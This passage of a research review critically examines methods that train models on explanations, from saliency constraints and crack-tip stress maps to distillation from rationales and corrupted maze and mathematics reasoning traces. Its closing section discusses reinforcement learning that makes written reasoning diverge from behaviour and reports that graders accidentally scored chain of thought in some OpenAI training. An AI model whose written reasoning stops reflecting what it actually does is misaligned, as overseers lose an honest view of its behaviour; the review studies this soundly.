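Rao and colleagues' results on bird photographs point in the same direction. In their ordinary network, guidance at the last layer improved overall accuracy far more than guidance at the input, where plain gradients are used. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) investigates another option, correcting several attributions at once. The result of at most 1.6 points therefore holds for penalties on input gradients and may be too low for other ways of constraining attributions.

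To combine the objectives, Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights they had found for each one separately, and they acknowledge that joint tuning might have done better. But Ying and colleagues also tuned the weights one at a time, and their combination still outperformed the individual objectives. A difference between the two searches may matter more. The five weights Dembinsky and colleagues tried did not include zero, so an objective that did harm at every weight still entered the combination. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, so it may have reduced the benefit of the others.

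All the images are synthetic, with exact outlines and a cue that the researchers could describe completely. This particularly favours sufficiency, because a loose outline around a real object would leave some background in the copies. The researchers call for tests on natural shortcuts, especially in medical imaging.

### Targets from the physics of cracks

Dembinsky and colleagues write that even attribution constraints can be useful when the rationales are causally grounded and fit the process that generated the data. Their example is a study of metal fatigue, *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025).

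The task is to find the tip of a growing crack in a sheet of aluminium alloy. Cameras record how far each point of the surface moves under load, and a network marks the pixels where the tip probably is. Measurements along the crack contain artefacts, and an unguided network tends to rely on that region. To direct the network to a better region, Talies and colleagues used a standard physics formula for the stress around a crack tip. They fitted it to each measurement and used the resulting stress map as the target. Training rewarded high cosine similarity between the target and a heatmap from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

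The experiment compared two versions of the stress map with two deliberately misleading targets. The binary version marks all points above a stress threshold equally, and the gradual one fades as the stress falls. The misleading targets highlight either a square in the bottom right corner or both right-hand corners. Each row of the table averages ten runs. "Reliability" is the share of images for which the network marks exactly one connected region, measured here on the test set least like the training data. The deletion score measures faithfulness, and lower is better.

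| Target | Validation loss | Reliability on the shifted set | Deletion score before and after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, binary | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Stress, gradual | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.28 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| Misleading square | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Misleading corners | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.60, 0.60 |

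The binary stress map did best, with a statistically significant lead in reliability over every other version. Both stress maps lowered the validation loss and made the heatmaps more faithful, while the misleading targets made them less faithful. The content of the target therefore mattered, which the clothing study did not test.

Physical grounding alone was not enough. The gradual map comes from the same formula as the binary one, but its reliability on the shifted images was 0.67, below that of the unguided network and both misleading targets. Reliability is also a weak substitute for accuracy, which can't be measured on the shifted images because they have no labels. A network that marks one neat region in the wrong place can still get a full reliability score. Talies and colleagues evaluated each network at the point in training where its validation loss was lowest. They say the results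 show the best achievable performance of each strategy, not what to expect in use, although the same rule applied to every row.

The stress map may also help for a reason unrelated to physics. Stress is highest near the tip, so the map marks roughly where the answer is in each training image, over a wider area than the 5-by-5-pixel label. The misleading targets highlight the same corners in every image, so they don't help locate the tip. Stress maps taken from other images would be a stricter control, because they would look just as physical but highlight the wrong place.

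## Training on explanations that models produce

In the experiments so far, the information about relevant evidence came from outside the model, usually from a person. Some researchers instead use explanations that a model produces, either saliency maps or written reasoning. This saves annotators work, but training no longer draws on their knowledge of which evidence is relevant. A network that relies on a shortcut may mark the shortcut as relevant, and a passage of reasoning may improve accuracy even if it has nothing to do with the problem.

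### Masking the features with the smallest gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted less noisy saliency maps without human annotation. They reasoned that irrelevant features should have gradients close to zero, whereas in practice gradients fluctuate all over an image. Their procedure, saliency guided training, repeats three steps for every batch of examples:

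1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature.
2. Make a copy $\tilde x$ of the example in which new content replaces the $k$ features with the smallest gradients.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labels, and the second penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the copy. Ismail and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. In images, they replaced half of the pixels with random values. In texts, they replaced 60–80% of the words, each with the nearest high-scoring word before it, which keeps the text the same length.

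As printed, the algorithm sorts gradients by signed value, so it would mask features with strongly negative gradients first. Elsewhere the paper describes these features as informative, so the researchers presumably meant to sort by absolute value.

This is an input-changing objective in which the network determines its own mask. On CIFAR-10, it took about 3.3 times as long as ordinary training. Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi (2021) report in *Supplementary Materials* that accuracy stayed about the same, at 99.3% instead of 99.4% on handwritten digits, 91.5% instead of 92.0% on CIFAR-10, and 89.8% instead of 88.9% on film reviews. All the test data came from the same source as the training data.

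### Tests that resemble the training

For text, Ismail and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better. Both are averaged over tests that take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the highest-scoring. The table gives the results for input gradients and for random word scores. FEVER is a fact-checking task, and e-SNLI is a natural language inference task.

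| Data and measure | Ordinary training | Saliency guided training | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

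The sufficiency test favours the method because it measures what the training penalises, which is a change in the output when low-scoring words are removed. The two differ only in what replaces those words. A network could therefore improve its test score by becoming less sensitive to missing words in general. Even with this advantage, the guided network's gradients did worse than random word scores on FEVER and e-SNLI. Ismail and colleagues suggest that cutting a text down to a few words may itself have disturbed the predictions.

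Comprehensiveness is a fairer test because training never removes the highest-scoring words. It improved on all three datasets, but only the gain on film reviews was sizeable. A similar test on handwritten digits gave a clearer result. When the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels with black background, accuracy fell faster for the guided network, and the area under its accuracy curve was 46% smaller. This is good evidence that the gradients identified the pixels the network needed.

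They also used artificial time series with known informative features. For a convolutional network, the gradient's precision relative to a random ranking rose from 0.106 to 0.168. It remained worse than random for a transformer and an ordinary recurrent network.

The benefit is less apparent with another attribution method. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, applied saliency guided training to eight sets of photographs and checked the networks with Grad-CAM instead of input gradients. Saliency guided training improved sufficiency on three sets and comprehensiveness on three, compared with ordinary training.

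### When the shortcut has the largest gradient

Training on a faithful map may strengthen a shortcut if the map highlights it. Suppose that a patient's record contains two genuine signs of disease, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a shortcut, $x_3$. Each is +1 or −1, and in the training data all three equal the label. A network has learned the score

$$S = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$$

This network relies partly on the shortcut, but the two genuine signs together outweigh it. If the shortcut becomes random, the network is still right every time.

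However, the shortcut has the largest gradient. If saliency guided training masks the two features with the smallest gradients, it replaces both genuine signs with random values and penalises the resulting change in the output, which pushes their weights towards zero. The score $S = 7x_3$ gives the same outputs on the training data and has no penalty, but it is right only half the time when the shortcut is random. Training has made the network worse, although its saliency map is cleaner and perfectly faithful.

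Saliency guided training's only safeguard against this is the loss on the labels, which the model can keep low by using the shortcut. Ismail and colleagues present their method as an alternative to training with human explanations. It may be an alternative for making maps more faithful, but it can't supply the information that the token on an X-ray is irrelevant.

### A second network that draws the masks

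Hong and colleagues propose ALIGN, a method that trains an ordinary image classifier and a second network, the masker, in turn. The masker is a small convolutional network that produces a map $r(x)$, with values near 1 in the parts of the image it treats as relevant and near 0 elsewhere, the reverse of an irrelevance mask.

The masker's training compares the classifier's confidence in the correct class $y$ on the marked region with its confidence on the rest of the image:

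$$d = f_y(x\odot r) - f_y(x\odot(1-r)), \qquad L_{\text{mask}} = (d-1)^2 + \lambda_1\|r\|_1 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term is lowest when the classifier is certain of the class given only the marked region and assigns it no probability given only the rest of the image. The second keeps the region small, and the third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The classifier's training then pulls its Grad-CAM heatmap $A$ towards the masker's map:

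$$L_{\text{class}} = \ell(f(x),y) + \lambda_3\,\text{BCE}(A, r) + \lambda_4 L_{\text{mix}}$$

The last term uses blends of two images of the same class. The classifier should recognise the blend, and its heatmap for the blend should be the corresponding blend of the two images' heatmaps. Hong and colleagues adapted this term from an earlier method, DRE.

The masker learns from the class labels and the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 when shown only the metal token and 0.60 when shown only the lungs. A map that marks the token has $d = 0.35$ and a first term of 0.42, while a map that marks the lungs has $d = -0.35$ and a first term of 1.82. The masker therefore learns to mark the token, and the classifier's heatmap moves towards the token. Marking both could lower the first term further, but the size penalty discourages marking an area as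 large as the lungs.

ALIGN first trains the classifier without the masker to make the early maps less erratic. This might help, but it also gives the classifier time to learn an easy shortcut. ALIGN also requires regions to be small and smooth, which might help by excluding scattered pixels and most large backgrounds, but does not exclude a token or a coloured patch. Human bounding boxes avoid the circularity because people draw them without consulting the classifier.

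Hong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for good masks. It assumes that the mask already separates the object from the background, so it can't show that the masker will find such a mask. One step is also wrong as printed. It limits the change in a model's mean squared error between training and test data to four times the change in its average output, provided that the labels are distributed in the same way. This fails for a model that relies on a background cue, which is the kind of shortcut the method should prevent. Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and the model outputs the value of a cue that equals the label in training and is random in the test. The average output is 0 both times, so the limit is 0, but the error rises from 0 to 2.

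The researchers compared the masker with Segment Anything, a general network for dividing images into objects. Several classifiers were more accurate when the researchers blurred everything outside the masker's region than when they blurred everything outside Segment Anything's. This test favours the masker, because its training rewards regions that keep a classifier confident. Volunteers, whose judgements are more independent of that training, preferred the masker's regions in 149 cases and Segment Anything's in 115, a modest lead.

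### ALIGN on unfamiliar photographs

To test how well the classifiers generalise, Hong and colleagues used VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections with the same five classes. They trained on one collection and tested on the other three. Each cell below gives the average accuracy (%) on the three test collections, calculated from their results.

| Training collection | Labels only | Saliency guided training | DRE | ALIGN |
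|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| LabelMe | 71.2 | 73.9 | 66.5 | 77.2 |
| Caltech101 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| SUN09 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Average | 64.6 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 65.9 |

ALIGN had the highest accuracy for 8 of the 12 pairs of training and test collections but did worse than training on labels alone in the other four, although Hong and colleagues describe it as consistently better. Its average lead over labels alone was 1.3 points, mostly from the models trained on LabelMe. Hong and colleagues report no standard deviations, so readers can't tell how much of this is chance. Saliency guided training lowered average accuracy, mainly because the models trained with it on Caltech101 did badly.

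These photographs contain no planted shortcut, so a gain could have come from something other than the model using better evidence. The collections also differ in many ways besides their backgrounds.

Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method, help to identify what the masker contributes. Hong and colleagues report these only for test images from the same source as the training images. They used the four VLCS collections and four locations from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs. Averaged over all eight, accuracy was:

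- 84.2% with the learned masks
- 82.8% without the explanation loss
- 82.4% with each pixel's brightness as the mask
- 82.1% with masks from Segment Anything

The learned masks did best, but average accuracy doesn't support the paper's claim that any external mask is better than none. The brightness mask is the closest the paper has to a random-explanation control, since brightness has no general connection with the object. On VOC2007 it scored 86.90%, almost the same as the learned masks' 86.91%. The learned masks did clearly better at some of the wildlife locations, so their content may have mattered there.

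ALIGN without the explanation loss has the same results as DRE in every figure, which suggests that they come from the same runs. If so, the DRE column in the table above also shows performance under a shift without the masks. ALIGN averaged 1.7 points higher than DRE and did better on 9 of the 12 pairs, but from SUN09 to Caltech101 it scored 65.8%, compared with 83.2% for DRE.

### Rationales from a larger language model

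Written reasoning can come from another model, which may contain knowledge that the model being trained lacks. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to train T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. They prompted PaLM with a few worked examples to make it write a short rationale before each answer. For a question about how much more carpet a room needs, the rationale might include the rule that area is length times width.

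The small model then learned two tasks, with a prefix on the input to indicate which output it should produce:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

The first term of the loss trains the model to give the label, and the second trains it to write PaLM's rationale. In use, the model only has to give the label, so any benefit from the rationales must come from how they changed its weights during training.

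Trained with human labels, the 220-million-parameter model needed only 12.5% of the e-SNLI training data to beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. On three other datasets, covering inference, common sense and arithmetic, it needed 20–75% fewer examples. A 770-million-parameter T5 model trained on 80% of the data for one benchmark outperformed PaLM itself.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows that training on rationales helped, but not why. The model may have learned from the rationales' content, such as the rule about area. It may also have benefited from their vocabulary and layout, or just from having more text to train on.

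Length matters more when a model writes its reasoning before the answer, as many newer models do. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), and each new token becomes part of its input, so a longer passage allows more computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", which carry intermediate results from one step of computation to the next, from "reasoning text", which is the same tokens as a person would read them. The tokens could help the model reach its answer even if the text doesn't correctly describe how it did so. Experiments that corrupt the training text can help test whether this happens.

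### Reasoning about the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of steps so far and estimated distance to the goal. The trace lists both numbers for every cell the algorithm considers or explores, so a program can check whether each step of the trace is valid.

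To corrupt the reasoning, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each maze kept its own final path but had a trace describing a search through a different maze. This is the textual counterpart of a random saliency map.

Most of their models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on traces written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. The Wilson, Kruskal and DFS mazes have no loops, but the cave-like mazes and those with random walls may have them.

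| Model and training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Cave | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| From scratch, random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
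| Pretrained, Wilson | None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Pretrained, Wilson | Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Pretrained, Wilson | Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Traces greatly improved the models trained from scratch on Wilson mazes, and it hardly mattered whether the traces belonged to the right maze. On mazes with random walls, models trained on swapped traces did much better than those trained on correct ones, and a second run from different starting weights gave a similar result. Similarly, random maps had reproduced the gains from human maps in visual question answering.

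This shows that these models didn't need a correct search of the maze they were given. The content of the trace may still matter, because a swapped trace describes a real maze and so shows which cells are neighbours and how costs add up along a path. An equally long trace of meaningless tokens would test whether that general knowledge matters, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Swapped traces may also have outperformed correct ones simply because models trained on them produced fewer malformed traces. For the models trained on random walls, 31.1% of the traces were malformed after training on correct traces, compared with 4.5% after training on swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that models often kept writing up to the 32,000-token limit without reaching a solution.

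With the pretrained model, however, fine-tuning on swapped traces worked slightly worse than fine-tuning on solutions alone for the three kinds of maze without loops, and much worse for the cave-like ones. Correct traces raised accuracy on DFS mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%. Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with the others, since swapped traces greatly improved on the model before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on solutions alone did too, so it is the appropriate baseline, and only correct traces improved on it substantially. They acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included mazes.

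### Corrupted solutions to mathematics problems

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted long solutions to mathematics problems in several ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a pretrained model, on 4,618 solutions written by another model. Each solution had a long passage of reasoning, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy explanation of the answer. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

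| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| No words such as "wait" or "alternatively" | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All reasoning steps taken from other problems | 44.5 |

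The paper gives 56.7% as the average without fine-tuning, but the four scores average 54.2%, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the text. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. AIME, one of the four tests, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.8 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The digits support this less than they seem to. If 70% of the digits are random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are unchanged and a tenth of the random ones are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and then writes the most probable digit will usually write the right one. When all the digits are random, the right digit is no more common than any other, which would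 explain the drop from 62.0% to 2.7%. Similarly, a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps.

The steps from other problems are the closest match to the swapped maze traces, and training on them left the model less accurate than training on no reasoning steps at all. But a swapped maze trace is a complete search in the right order, while Li and colleagues replaced each step separately, which made the reasoning incoherent as well as irrelevant. Training on steps from the right problem in random order, which are incoherent but relevant, gave an accuracy of 56.1%, nearly 12 points higher than training on steps from other problems. This suggests that relevance matters in addition to order.

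### Content, form and length

In the mathematics experiments, learning the form and length of reasoning was not enough to improve accuracy. After fine-tuning on solutions with two thirds of the reasoning steps deleted, the model used 45 times as many words such as "wait" and wrote nine times as much as before, but its accuracy was slightly lower. After training on steps in random order, it wrote more than after training on correct solutions, and more than 92% of its answers opened with a phrase that signals a correction or a check, even though there was nothing yet to correct.

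Structure, as Li and colleagues use the term, is therefore more than the appearance of the text. A step that corrects an earlier one has to follow it and refer to what it contains, and this connection between steps is part of the content of the reasoning as a whole, even if a wrong number in one step does little damage.

By contrast, the maze models trained from scratch gained from traces about the wrong maze. Both pretrained models did worse with irrelevant reasoning than with none, except on the few random-wall mazes that Qwen3-8B solved. The reason may be that a model without pretraining has to learn everything about grids and paths, and any maze trace helps with that. A pretrained model may already have this knowledge, so irrelevant reasoning helps it less and can displace useful habits. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in task and model size. Some evidence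 against it comes from a 2026 companion study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, which Valmeekam and colleagues describe as finding results similar to their own in pretrained models that answer questions.

Trace length can also be a poor measure of how much useful computation a model performs. Models trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for Wilson mazes that took A* more steps (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02. *Position* (2025), by largely the same group as the maze study, argues against treating a model's intermediate tokens as its thinking.

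### Rewards for answers and rewards for reasoning

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the maze models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths regardless of the traces. For the model trained from scratch on random walls, accuracy on that kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, both accuracy and the share of correct solutions with a valid trace rose.

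A developer might respond by rewarding valid-looking reasoning as well, but this can change the text more than the behaviour. OpenAI's stated practice, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), is to hide the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, from automated graders during reinforcement learning. But according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders accidentally scored it in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.
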